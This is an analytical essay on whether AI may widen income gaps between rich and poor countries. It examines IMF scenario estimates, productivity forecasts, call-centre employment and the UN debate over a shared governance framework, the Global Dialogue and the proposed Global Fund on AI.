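| Emerging markets in Asia, including Russia | 0.50 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
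| Low-income countries | 0.35 | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Rest of the world, mostly low-income | 0.35 | 0.7% | 2.2% |

World GDP would be 1.3% higher in the low scenario and nearly 4% higher in the high one. (The paper's introduction gives slightly larger gains for the United States, 1.9% and 5.6%.) China's gain is in the middle because it is well prepared but has many manufacturing jobs, which AI affects less.

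The United States gains twice as much as the low-income group, but the effect on the income gap is small. If American income starts at ten times that of a low-income country, the high scenario raises the ratio to about 10.26 and the low scenario to 10.09. The poorer country could offset even the larger increase by growing about a quarter of a percentage point faster each year for other reasons. So poor countries could still catch up overall, even if AI made the gap wider than it would otherwise be.

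The gap grows more when access is restricted. In one scenario, the researchers halved the productivity gains of low-income countries and of all emerging markets except China, to represent limits on exports of chips and other technology. Those countries' GDP gains fell by about one percentage point on average. The American gain became more than three times that of low-income countries, which would raise an income ratio of 10 between them to at least 10.35.

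Better preparation narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In another scenario, the index rises to 0.63 and 0.59 in the two groups of emerging markets and to 0.48 in low-income countries. That is a generous assumption, because Senegal, the best-prepared country listed in the low-income group, scores only 0.40. Cerutti and colleagues conclude that differences in growth would probably persist even with better preparation and access. This supports the view that complementary investment helps, but suggests that it can't eliminate those differences.

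The researchers expect the dollar and other rich countries' currencies to lose a little of their real value, because AI makes services such as education and health care cheaper to produce in rich countries and so lowers prices there relative to those elsewhere. An income gap measured at market exchange rates would therefore grow slightly less than one adjusted for price differences.

The main weakness of the estimate is that its conclusion follows largely from its assumptions. The researchers assume that gains rise with exposure and preparedness, and poor countries score lower on both. The model can therefore estimate roughly how much less they would gain if this assumption holds, but it can't test the assumption. It also leaves out unemployment, foreign ownership of companies and the difficulties of managing new technology. The researchers write in their abstract that AI "will exacerbate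 cross-country income inequality", but in their conclusion they more accurately describe the findings as "suggestive scenarios rather than definitive estimates".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Yoshua Bengio also chaired, cites one study in which AI's effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than twice that in low-income countries. The study appears to be the IMF paper, so the two reports should not count as independent evidence.

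### How large the gains might be

Economists using the same formula disagree by a factor of ten about the size of AI's gains. Cerutti and colleagues compare two estimates for the next ten years. The American economist Daron Acemoglu assumes that AI could affect tasks that earn 20% of wages, that it will be profitable to use in 23% of those tasks, and that it will save 27% of their labour costs. The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assume 60%, 50% and 40% for the same three figures.

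Labour is only part of the cost of production, so the labour savings must be multiplied by labour's share of that cost. Judging by their results, both calculations use a share of about 57%. Acemoglu's figures then give 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57, or about 0.7% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel's figures give about 6.8% over ten years, or about 0.7% a year. Their estimates for the decade range from 0.7% to 12.4%.

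If AI raises productivity only slightly, those gains alone can widen the income gap between countries only slightly. Suppose AI neither helps nor harms a poor country whose income is a tenth of a rich country's. A 0.7% gain in the rich country's income would raise the ratio of their incomes from 10 to 10.07, and a 6.8% gain would raise it to 10.68.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports an even wider range of estimates. Its lowest estimate puts AI's contribution to total factor productivity below 1% over ten years, and its intermediate estimates put GDP 5% to 7% higher over the same period. In a scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold, while real wages fall sharply and labour's share of income drops from about 60% towards zero. If this happened only in the rich country in the example, its income would rise to 100 times the poor country's.

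The Panel also cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and skilled forecasters. It reports their median forecast that AI will add about 1.2% a year to American productivity by 2030, or 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advances rapidly. Over five years, 1.2% a year adds up to about 6%. But a footnote describes the 1.2% as growth in total factor productivity, which would include progress unrelated to AI. If the footnote is right, AI's contribution is smaller than the main text suggests.

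The low forecasts may already be out of date. Even Aghion and Bunel based their estimates of cost savings on studies published in 2023, which tested early assistants for writing, programming and customer support. AI agents can now complete hours of programming work on their own. Economies may still take years to use that ability. The experts in the survey disagreed mainly about how labour markets would absorb AI, not whether it would advance.

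### Why the gains may come late

Economists use the productivity J-curve to explain why a new technology can improve quickly while national productivity hardly changes. Firms first spend time and money on complementary investment, which builds the skills and routines they need to use the technology. Statistics record the cost immediately but largely miss the value of those skills and routines. Measured productivity can therefore stagnate or fall before it rises, like the letter J.

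For example, a firm with 100 workers might produce 100 units a day. If ten of them spend a year preparing to use AI, the firm produces 90 units, and its output per worker falls by 10%. Once the ten return to production with better tools, the firm might produce 120 units a day.

If rich countries adopt AI first, they will also reach the low part of the curve first, so the income gap could narrow before it widens. Suppose output per worker is 100 in a rich country and 10 in a poor one. The rich country's output per worker falls to 98 while firms reorganise, then rises to 110. By then, the poor country's has risen to 10.3. The ratio between them goes from 10 to 9.8 and then to about 10.7, so an economist who stopped measuring during the dip would wrongly conclude that AI was reducing inequality.

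The Panel is right that weak results now don't rule out large gains later. But forecasters can also use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing result by saying that the rise is still to come. A better test would be whether firms are spending heavily on training and reorganisation, and whether the first to do so are becoming more productive. Cerutti and colleagues left a possible initial slump out of their model, so their estimates are a poor guide to the first few years.

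### The "next great divergence"

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution. According to its report *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), most countries were poor in 1800 and there was almost no income gap between regions, but by 1900 the industrial powers had become far richer than the rest. Historians call this the Great Divergence, and UNDP fears that AI could cause another.

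*The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025), a presentation of UNDP's report on Asia and the Pacific, describes two gaps. The capability gap is that rich countries can do more with AI because they have better infrastructure, skills and institutions. The vulnerability gap is that poorer countries have less protection when AI causes harm. For instance, a rich government can pay to retrain workers, but Viet Nam or the Philippines may lose jobs in exposed industries without enough money to respond.

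UNDP's publications differ on how likely divergence is. Philip Schellekens, its chief economist for the region, writes that the forces driving countries apart are "likely to dominate". The later article says they "may dominate", and only if governments fail to intervene. UNDP's 2025 press release, *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence*, uses "could".

Schellekens is also much more optimistic about growth than the IMF researchers. He writes in the presentation that AI could add 2% or more to annual GDP growth. An extra 2% a year would make an economy about 22% larger after ten years, four times the highest gain in the IMF researchers' table. He expects gains of 3% to 5% in finance but less than 1% in agriculture, which would favour countries with large financial industries. Much of his evidence that countries are unequally prepared comes from the same IMF index that Cerutti and colleagues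 used, so the two studies agree partly because they share data.

Historical research gives UNDP's argument some independent support. Schellekens cites the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who measured how many years new technologies took to reach each country and how intensively people then used them. Technologies have reached poor countries increasingly quickly, but the gap in how intensively countries use them has grown. That pattern fits the worry that a country can have access to AI and still gain little from it.

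But new technologies don't always widen income gaps between countries. Many Asian countries caught up with richer ones while computers and the internet were spreading, though Schellekens notes that this convergence was "only great for some". Colonial rule also helped cause the nineteenth-century divergence, so that period can't show what technology does by itself. Anthropic (2025) draws a similar parallel with electricity and the combustion engine, but warns only that AI could reverse the recent convergence if the countries that use it most also gain most from it. Economists have not yet established whether they do.

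### Profits and taxes

A country's GDP can rise while much of the benefit goes abroad. When a company in Malawi pays an American firm to use an AI model, the fee counts as an import, which reduces Malawi's gain in GDP. When a foreign-owned data centre in Malawi sends its profits abroad, those profits are included in Malawi's GDP but not in Malawians' income.

The Panel adds that even firms outside the AI industry have to pay the rents that dominant suppliers charge. In the example with equal adoption, the poor country gained 1.95%. If foreign suppliers took half of that gain in fees, the country would keep slightly under 1%, and the income ratio would rise to about 10.35 instead of 10.25. Counting the fees as income in the rich country would raise the ratio slightly more.

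The IMF researchers' model has no foreign ownership, so it leaves out profits that owners collect from another country and may understate the widening. But the price of AI has been falling fast, which suggests that customers currently keep much of the benefit. If AI replaced most human work, profits would matter far more, because almost all income would go to the owners of machines and other capital.

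The effect on taxes depends on who pays them and where. Suppose an outsourcing company in Manila pays $1 million a year in wages, and the government collects 15% of it, or $150,000, in tax. The company replaces half its staff with a foreign AI service that costs $300,000. The government loses $75,000 in tax on wages. If the company keeps the $200,000 it saves and pays 25% tax on the extra profit, the government recovers $50,000. If the company instead lowers its prices for American clients by the full $200,000, the government recovers nothing.

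The Panel asks what will happen to tax systems that depend on income from work if AI's gains go to owners of capital, but it gives no estimate. Lost tax revenue would probably matter more for middle-income countries such as the Philippines than for the poorest ones, where most people work informally and pay little income tax. It would also leave less money for the complementary investment that the Panel recommends.

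### Jobs in the United States and Denmark

If AI replaces workers in rich countries, it may also replace people abroad who do similar work for those countries. But the evidence from rich countries is mixed. Employment has fallen among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI, while Danish studies found almost no effect. The Panel calls the early evidence "institution-dependent", which suggests that labour-market institutions explain the difference.

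A simpler explanation is that the studies measured different things. The American result compares workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations with others of the same age. The Danish result covers a broader group. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, national studies in both Denmark and the United States found that AI had no effect on total employment.

A large effect on young workers can be hard to see in national employment figures. If young people in exposed occupations held 2% of all jobs, a 15% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by only 0.3%, even if nobody else took those jobs.

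The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a column by the economist J.C. Punongbayan, summarises newer American findings that fit this explanation. In August, researchers at Stanford University reported that employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI was still lagging in payroll data up to June 2026, mostly because employers were hiring fewer of them. They called their results early indicators rather than proof that AI was the cause. In June, Yale University's Budget Lab found no clear link between the use of AI and changes in employment or unemployment across the United States.

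Institutions may still matter, since Denmark's strong unions and heavy spending on retraining could soften the effects of AI. But comparing young workers in one country with a broader group in another can't show how much difference they make.

People in poorer countries may also use AI in a way that replaces more work. Anthropic found that users in countries with low use of Claude were more likely to hand it whole tasks instead of working through them with it, even after adjusting for the kinds of task. This is weak evidence about jobs, though, because the early users of one product in a poor country are unlikely to be typical workers.

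### Call centres and other income from abroad

Call centres are the clearest test of whether AI is taking work from poorer countries. They employ large numbers of people for conversations that chatbots can increasingly handle, and many of their customers live in rich countries.

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that the number of call-centre workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The number has been lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, but in no other quarter since 2009. The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

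Revelio, a workforce data company, also compared employment in call centres with employment in other office work in middle-income countries. The two followed similar trends before the release of ChatGPT. Afterwards, employment stalled or declined in call centres but kept growing in other office work. This makes a general economic slowdown a less likely cause, but it doesn't rule out other changes specific to call centres.

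The Philippine figures appear to contradict this. The country's industry association reports that contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of about 3.7%, bringing the total to 1.68 million. Including information technology services, the industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion.

Both sets of figures can be right. Suppose companies employ 100,000 call-centre agents, 30,000 of them abroad. AI takes over a fifth of the work, so they need only 80,000. If they also move more of the remaining jobs abroad to save money, raising the foreign share from 30% to 45%, they will employ 36,000 agents there. Employment abroad will have risen by 20% even though total employment has fallen by 20%.

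AI can encourage companies to move work abroad. Fortune (2026) reports that an early AI tool for translating eBay listings increased international exports by 17.5%. The economist Emma Harrington suggests that AI is now making labour easier to trade between countries in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the opposite possibility, that cheap automation at home could give companies less reason to send work abroad. The Philippine industry may be growing because easier trade has so far outweighed automation, but that could change as AI improves.

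The two sources also count different things. The Philippine total includes office work other than answering calls and covers 2025, while Revelio's figures run into 2026. As The Straits Times points out, employment might have grown faster without AI. The industry has cut its target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million at best. But reaching the original target from 1.9 million would have required growth of about 9.6% a year, so it may have been too ambitious. Proposed American restrictions on foreign call centres could also be discouraging clients.

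Jamaica has done much worse. Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026) reports that employment in outsourcing fell by a third in two years, to about 40,000. The president of the industry's association blamed low productivity, a shortage of workers and Hurricane Melissa. The hurricane struck in October 2025, so it can explain only the later losses. An industry looking for new clients also has a reason to play down AI's role. Still, the figures don't show that AI caused the losses.

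So far, AI has not caused a general collapse of service exports from developing countries. The warning signs are clearer for workers who have to leave their jobs. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of former call-centre workers who changed jobs moved into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

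The poorest countries have few call centres to lose, but AI may keep them from getting richer as the Philippines did, by selling office services abroad before developing more advanced industries. Employment data cannot yet show this effect, because the jobs would never be created.

AI could also affect a country's income through the money its migrants send home. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, 2026) estimates exposure to AI in 141 countries and finds that Europe and Central Asia are 50% more exposed than sub-Saharan Africa. Tajikistan's own exposure is below average, but counting the money sent by workers in Russia, which equals 37% of Tajikistan's GDP, raises it above average. If AI reduced those payments by a tenth, Tajikistan would lose income worth 3.7% of GDP, more than the IMF researchers expect low-income countries to gain from AI in ten years. But many Tajik migrants work in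 construction, which AI affects less than office work, so Russia's overall exposure may exaggerate the risk to them.

### What is missing from poor countries

Most of the evidence on AI and the economy comes from rich countries, as both the Panel and Murugan acknowledge. Even the IMF researchers' figure for low-income countries such as Cambodia and Senegal starts from a simulation of the British economy, adjusted for exposure to AI and preparedness for it. The researchers did not measure how much firms in those countries save when they use AI.

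Reports can also repeat American findings as if they applied generally. In its article on Asia and the Pacific, UNDP reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 5%, but does not say where. In the presentation, Schellekens notes that the underlying study uses American data and advises readers to be cautious.

The missing evidence could strengthen or weaken the Panel's warning. AI might save more in poor countries than in rich ones, as optimists expect, which might narrow the income gap. It might also save less in poor countries if they lack complementary investment. Studies in rich countries can help show how much those countries will gain, but the warning also requires poor countries to gain proportionally less. Murugan's finding that high-income countries are more exposed to AI supports that part of the warning, as does lower use of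 AI in the South, but the size of the savings is still mostly an assumption.

Researchers could fill this gap by giving AI tools to randomly chosen firms in several low-income countries and following their output, costs, wages and payments to foreign suppliers for a few years. The results would replace the assumed 15% in the formula with measured savings, and would show how much of the money stayed in the country.

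## The dispute over a shared international framework

Poor countries could lose out from AI because they lack money, skills and influence over the technology, and few of them can do much about that alone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI proposed no rules or institutions for governments to adopt, though some accounts credit it with proposing a shared framework for tackling the problem. *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a summary from Fudan University in China, has a section headed "The Report Aims to Propose a Preliminary Framework Based on Common Evidence", but the framework it describes is a way of organising evidence.

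### What the Panel wrote

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that governments regulate AI separately and sometimes in conflict with one another. According to the panel, some have passed laws with "fundamentally contradictory rules and compliance costs", and countries lack comparable standards for evaluating models. The panel adds that this fragmentation is not inevitable and that there is still time to establish shared evidence standards and coordinate global oversight.

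That is the closest the Panel comes to calling for a framework, and it says only that governments still have time to cooperate. Shared evidence standards would commit governments to much less than shared rules would. Two governments could agree on how to test whether a model helps criminals write malware, but one might ban the models that fail while the other only publishes the results. The Panel doesn't explain what "global oversight" would involve or who would do it.

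Its suggestions for closing the AI divide are a list of separate measures.

| Aim | Measures the Panel lists | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Local data centres, with reliable energy and clear copyright law to attract investors | The country and its investors |
| Talent | Regional residencies, joint doctorates, AI lessons in schools, retraining for public servants | The country, sometimes with foreign universities |
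| Local adaptation | Open-weight models, preferential API access, credits for computing | AI companies |
| Oversight | National and regional AI safety institutes, technical experts on loan to regulators | The country or its neighbours |
| Scale | Pooling data, money, computing power, energy and talent; the Global Fund on AI | The countries and donors that join |

None of these measures requires every country to accept the same rules. Kenya could set up a safety institute, a public body that tests AI models for dangers, without waiting for other countries.

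The Panel wants AI developers, governments and scientists to talk to each other regularly. It finds the existing venues, such as AI summits and technical standards bodies, "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for hosting these talks alongside them. It also thinks the UN could help coordinate global standards and safety benchmarks for open-source AI, but it doesn't suggest any particular standard.

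The Panel is cautious here largely because its mandate is not to prescribe policy. Even without that limit, it would have had trouble choosing a framework based on the evidence. It counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and reports that few people have measured whether they work.

### Stronger words at the launch

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had written about shared standards of evidence, but Guterres went further and asked for shared rules when he presented its report on 1 July. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, he warned that the more AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have, and he told governments "do not wait". The Panel's press release doesn't contain that phrase, but in it he urges leaders to act "together, and without delay", so the transcript probably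 captures his meaning.

Bengio and Ressa, the Panel's co-chairs, raised expectations of the Global Dialogue's meeting in Geneva the following week. Ressa said the prescribing would happen there, and Bengio said the Dialogue had a political mandate to find convergence among governments. But the General Assembly created the Dialogue to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Governments could use these discussions to prepare an agreement, but the Dialogue cannot impose one.

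Bengio came close to a recommendation himself. He said most countries had no chance of managing the scale of investment in advanced AI on their own. When a Reuters reporter suggested that the Global South would therefore need some broader initiative, he replied, "I didn't say it, but yeah."

He also explained more clearly than the report does when inequality would grow. If AI capabilities level off soon, he expects other countries to catch up quickly. If capabilities keep growing exponentially, he thinks the gap between the haves and the have-nots is "likely to grow". "Likely" is stronger than the report's "may", but he applied it only to the second scenario and said nobody knows which will happen.

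### The vote in the General Assembly

Governments had already divided over the Panel's existence. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 appointments, and the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The Philippine outlet Inquirer reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

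According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. Neither body can regulate anything, but a government that believes it is winning a contest over AI has a reason to oppose even the first step towards common rules.

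Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The UN's summary gives no reasons for Paraguay's or Tunisia's positions.

The vote is good evidence that most governments wanted a scientific panel, but because they were voting on a list of names, it is poor evidence that they want common rules.

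### What governments want

The United States objects to governance through the UN more than to international cooperation in general. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Yet the US government has made agreements with partners it chose. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a June statement in favour of AI-led growth that 34 other countries signed, and Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare minerals. Ten partners joined Pax Silica in June, including five from Latin America but none from Africa.

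China supports the UN's work and asked the Panel in February to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". It is also setting up an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. At a conference there in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. China presents the organization as a way to share AI with countries that have less of it. China would also gain customers and influence, much as American companies do when they supply a health service in Africa.

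The European Union (EU) mainly wants the science to be independent. In June, before the report came out, it asked the Panel how it handled conflicts of interest, how it would report scientific disagreements and how it gathered evidence from developing countries where data are scarce. The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), another automatic transcript, shows that the EU accepted that the Panel would not set rules. The EU needs UN rules less than most because it has its own binding AI law, although this summer it postponed the obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. In Geneva its representative warned against a race to the bottom, in which countries weaken their rules to attract companies.

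The Group of 77 (G77), the bloc of 134 developing countries, asks for the most. In February it called for "comprehensive international frameworks" to guarantee developing countries a fair part in governing AI. In June it also asked for affordable finance, technology transfer and access to data. It questioned whether the Panel's report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". Brazil supported common technical standards, calling systems that work together an economic necessity for developing nations.

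Members of the bloc do not all want the same thing, however. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects leaders' statements from September. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models and strategies. Nigeria's vice president said his country would not surrender its technological future to "paranoia", and Argentina promised not to regulate AI in advance. Barbados wanted rules that every state had had the chance to shape, but Argentina might well find such a framework too restrictive.

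In June, Saudi Arabia delivered a statement for the Arab Group, which includes the Gulf states. The group wants global governance by consensus, with fair access to technology, computing and data so that the digital gap does not widen. It also insists on each state's sovereign right to set its own AI policy, with allowance for national and cultural values. Requiring consensus would let any government block a rule it disliked. The statement is an imperfect guide to the Gulf states' own interests because the group also includes poor countries such as Yemen and Sudan.

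The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has promoted charity as a way to spread AI. Al Mahmoud (2026), in *Emirates Foundation links up with Responsible AI*, describes an agreement signed in New York in September as the latest step in a UAE-led push for philanthropic AI. Such donations can expand access to AI, but donors decide who receives them.

### The Geneva meeting

The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July. ITU (2026) reported that Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, hoped the meeting would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference that founded the UN.

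More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries, while Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives 2,200 from over 100. CADE's figures are probably the best, since they accompany the official summary.

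If the figure of 163 delegations is right, the Geneva meeting included many more countries than earlier discussions of AI governance. UNCTAD counted 118 countries that had been absent from the major discussions, which left 75 taking part. Assuming all 163 delegations represented UN members, at least 88 came from countries that had been absent.

The organisers had spent six months collecting more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and that most of the other groups, which included companies, researchers and civil society, ranked safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty. Guterres called for a global governance system and for developing countries to be guaranteed access to AI.

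Speakers described disparities beyond those in chips and internet access. Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research group in Goa, pointed to "the lack of oversight capacity", according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. Developing countries need help to evaluate AI, set standards for buying it and report incidents. Linda Bonyo, who runs a digital law organisation in Nairobi, observed that a disproportionate share of the discussions happens in Geneva, which is expensive for most of the people they concern. Costa Rica's science minister argued that good governance does not require uniformity, and that countries could connect different approaches through shared standards and evidence.

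Haitao Song, a Chinese member of the Panel, told the meeting that gaps in infrastructure and frontier models limit the Global South's ability to assess AI, audit its security and set standards. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he also praised China for building capacity in developing countries through the UN and recommended open-source AI. He may be right about both, but Panel members are supposed to serve in a personal capacity, and praising one's own government fits poorly with that role.

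The meeting's two co-chairs produced a summary, which appeared by late September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces part of it. The co-chairs "observed four areas of emerging convergence". They found agreement that countries need capacity as well as access, and that persistent divides in computing, data, skills and institutions shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. This closely matches the Panel's argument, but the summary is two ambassadors' account of what they heard and does not commit any government.

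Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) that the Dialogue itself had called for a global governance system. This is misleading because, although Guterres and some of the participants had called for one, the United States had come to argue for something else.

### From Geneva to December

In September, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Türkiye's president asked for a UN convention on AI, the most ambitious of the proposals, which governments would still have to negotiate. Finland and Norway launched a narrower appeal to test the most capable models before release, agree on common standards and explore creating an international institution. According to Norway's government, 22 leaders supported the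 appeal.

The Security Council also discussed the dangers of advanced AI that month. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story. She objected to countries receiving standards they had played little part in writing.

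Outside the UN, the United States and China, which have most of the world's computing power, made a limited deal on handling AI incidents. They can evidently cooperate when they fear the same accident, but a deal between them doesn't guarantee anyone else a say.

The Panel's first thematic brief, also published in September, was about AI agents, not inequality. In October the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as the Dialogue's new co-chairs. They will lead its second meeting in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In November the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urged the co-chairs to organise that meeting around the Panel's findings. The May meeting could be the Dialogue's last, because the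 General Assembly has so far authorised only one more.

### Could common rules narrow the gap?

Speakers seldom explain how common rules would make poor countries less poor. The rules could plausibly do so in several ways, but most of these could also make those countries poorer.

A shared international framework could reduce the cost of selling AI across borders. A developer would save money if a common approval, valid in every country, cost less than all the separate national approvals combined. For example, a Kenyan company selling a medical tool in ten African countries, at $40,000 per approval, would pay $400,000. A common approval costing $150,000 would save it $250,000.

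But for a company that sells the same kind of tool only in Kenya, costs would rise from $40,000 to $150,000, which is 15% of revenue if it makes $1 million a year. Either amount would be negligible for a company with revenue of $100 billion. Common rules therefore help small developers that export and hurt those that don't, unless the rules are cheap to follow or exempt companies that sell only at home. Most developers start by selling at home, so a demanding common standard could prevent some companies in poor countries from growing large enough to export.

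Rules that cover only the most capable models, like those Finland and Norway want, largely avoid this problem. Hardly any company in a poor country trains such models, and a large developer can spread the cost of testing over millions of customers.

Common testing could also give poor countries information they can't afford to produce. A health ministry with no AI specialists could read another country's evaluation of a model before buying it. How useful this would be depends on who designs the tests. If the tests are all in English, a model could pass and still give dangerous advice in Tigrinya, which is spoken in northern Ethiopia, and nurses would trust it more because it was certified. A standard that required developers to publish results for each language would be far more useful to Ethiopia. The countries with the most testing experience are unlikely to be the first to think of this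 requirement, which is a good practical reason to include other countries when governments write the standard.

Safety rules could do the most damage by restricting open-weight models. The Panel wants to reduce the risk that criminals misuse them, and one way is to keep the most capable models closed. That would protect countries with weak defences against cyberattacks, but it would also deprive them of models that no foreign supplier can withdraw. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, had a similar worry about proposals to slow down frontier AI. He took the proposals seriously but told the Security Council that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

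Bengio's two scenarios suggest that slowing the leaders could narrow the gap. The price of a given level of AI performance falls quickly, so if the most advanced models stopped improving for two years, poorer countries could soon afford something nearly as good. But the pause would also delay better models that those countries could otherwise have bought cheaply a few years later. They might end up closer to the rich countries but with worse AI than they would have had without the pause. If the limit also applied to newcomers, it would protect the leaders from competition.

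A rule on access would have the most direct effect on incomes. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models in June, other governments had no right to be notified or to appeal. A treaty could grant both rights. In a simulation by Cerutti and colleagues at the IMF, restricted access to AI reduced the GDP gains of affected developing countries by about one percentage point, which gives a rough idea of what reliable access might be worth. This rule would help poor countries most, but it is one of the least likely to pass because the United States would have to accept limits on its own export controls, and it objects even to a panel of scientists.

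### Money for capacity

Safety rules mainly prevent harm. They don't provide the trained nurses, digitised patient records and electricity for clinics that the Panel thinks turn access to AI into higher productivity. These need money, which governments had in mind when they ranked capacity-building first. The South Centre told the Geneva meeting that commitments need financing and measurable progress.

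A fund would also require less international agreement than a rule for frontier models. It could start with a few willing donors, while a rule would achieve little without the United States and China, whose companies build almost all of these models.

In remarks in New Delhi in February, published as *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*, Guterres set a $3 billion target for his proposed fund, which would support skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems" in developing countries. He pointed out that this is less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle together are expected to spend about the same amount on capital investment every day and a half this year.

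If $3 billion were shared equally among the 118 countries in UNCTAD's count, each would get about $25 million. Over five years, that would pay for a team of 50 specialists in each country to test models, advise ministries and train officials, but it would not be enough to train a frontier model.

The fund also would not pay for spreading AI through an economy. If a clinic spends $1,800 a month on training, record-keeping and other costs of using AI, $25 million would cover about 230 clinics for five years, with nothing left for schools, farms or the team of specialists. The fund could make poor countries better informed buyers and regulators of AI, but it would have to attract much larger investments from governments and companies to raise those countries' average incomes noticeably.

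The fund is still a proposal. Congo's prime minister described it that way when she supported it in September, and the Fudan University summary lists how to finance and run it among the questions that need early study. McNeil's objection, that technology companies might contribute their own products instead of cash, would be easiest to address now, while the fund has no donors who might be offended. The fund's rules could let each country choose its own suppliers and require that any purchase can be moved to another supplier.

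Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. His successor must decide whether to keep asking for the $3 billion, and will have about four months to find donors before governments meet again in New York.

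## How the press in the Arab world and Europe reported the warning

The claim that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI proposed a shared framework dates from the morning of the report's release. The Irish Examiner published *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*, a Guardian story, at 11:16 Irish time on 1 July 2026, nearly five hours before the official launch in New York. Outlets in Pakistan and Ukraine repeated the phrase. By the next morning, the Saudi newspaper Okaz was reporting that inequality might widen unless countries agreed on such a framework.

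Six stories, four from European outlets and two from Arab newspapers, show how the warning changed as it spread. Only one of the Arab newspapers' stories is in Arabic, and none of the six comes from a national newspaper in France, Germany, Italy or Spain. Six stories are too few to show how Arab or European journalists generally covered the report, and they are even weaker evidence of public opinion. Asharq Al-Awsat, Al-Ahram or Al Jazeera's Arabic service, for example, may have covered the report quite differently.

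### The Guardian's story

The Guardian led on inequality, although the UN's press release stressed a different finding, that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI. The release mentioned inequality only in a quotation from Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, who is not on the Panel. The Guardian quoted several passages that are not in the release, so its reporter had evidently read the report.

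The headline and the first sentence both keep the Panel's "may", but the story is less precise about what kind of inequality the Panel means. The evidence it cites covers differences in AI use, computing power, languages and internet access, but not wages, productivity or national incomes. It omits the two sentences in which the Panel warns that AI may reinforce inequalities or widen gaps, as well as the Panel's view that AI could also narrow the development divide. Readers could easily conclude that the Panel had shown how a gap in AI leads to a gap in income.

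The phrase "shared framework" appears in the summary under the headline and again in the first sentence, but the story never explains what the framework contains. The suggestions it lists, such as building data centres and teaching AI in schools, are things countries can do separately. The Guardian calls the report a "toolkit", which describes these suggestions fairly. Maria Ressa, one of the Panel's co-chairs, told reporters that the report "lays out the levers that exist", but listing them does not make them a common framework. The Guardian went too far in writing that the Panel "advises" lagging countries to consider investing in computing.

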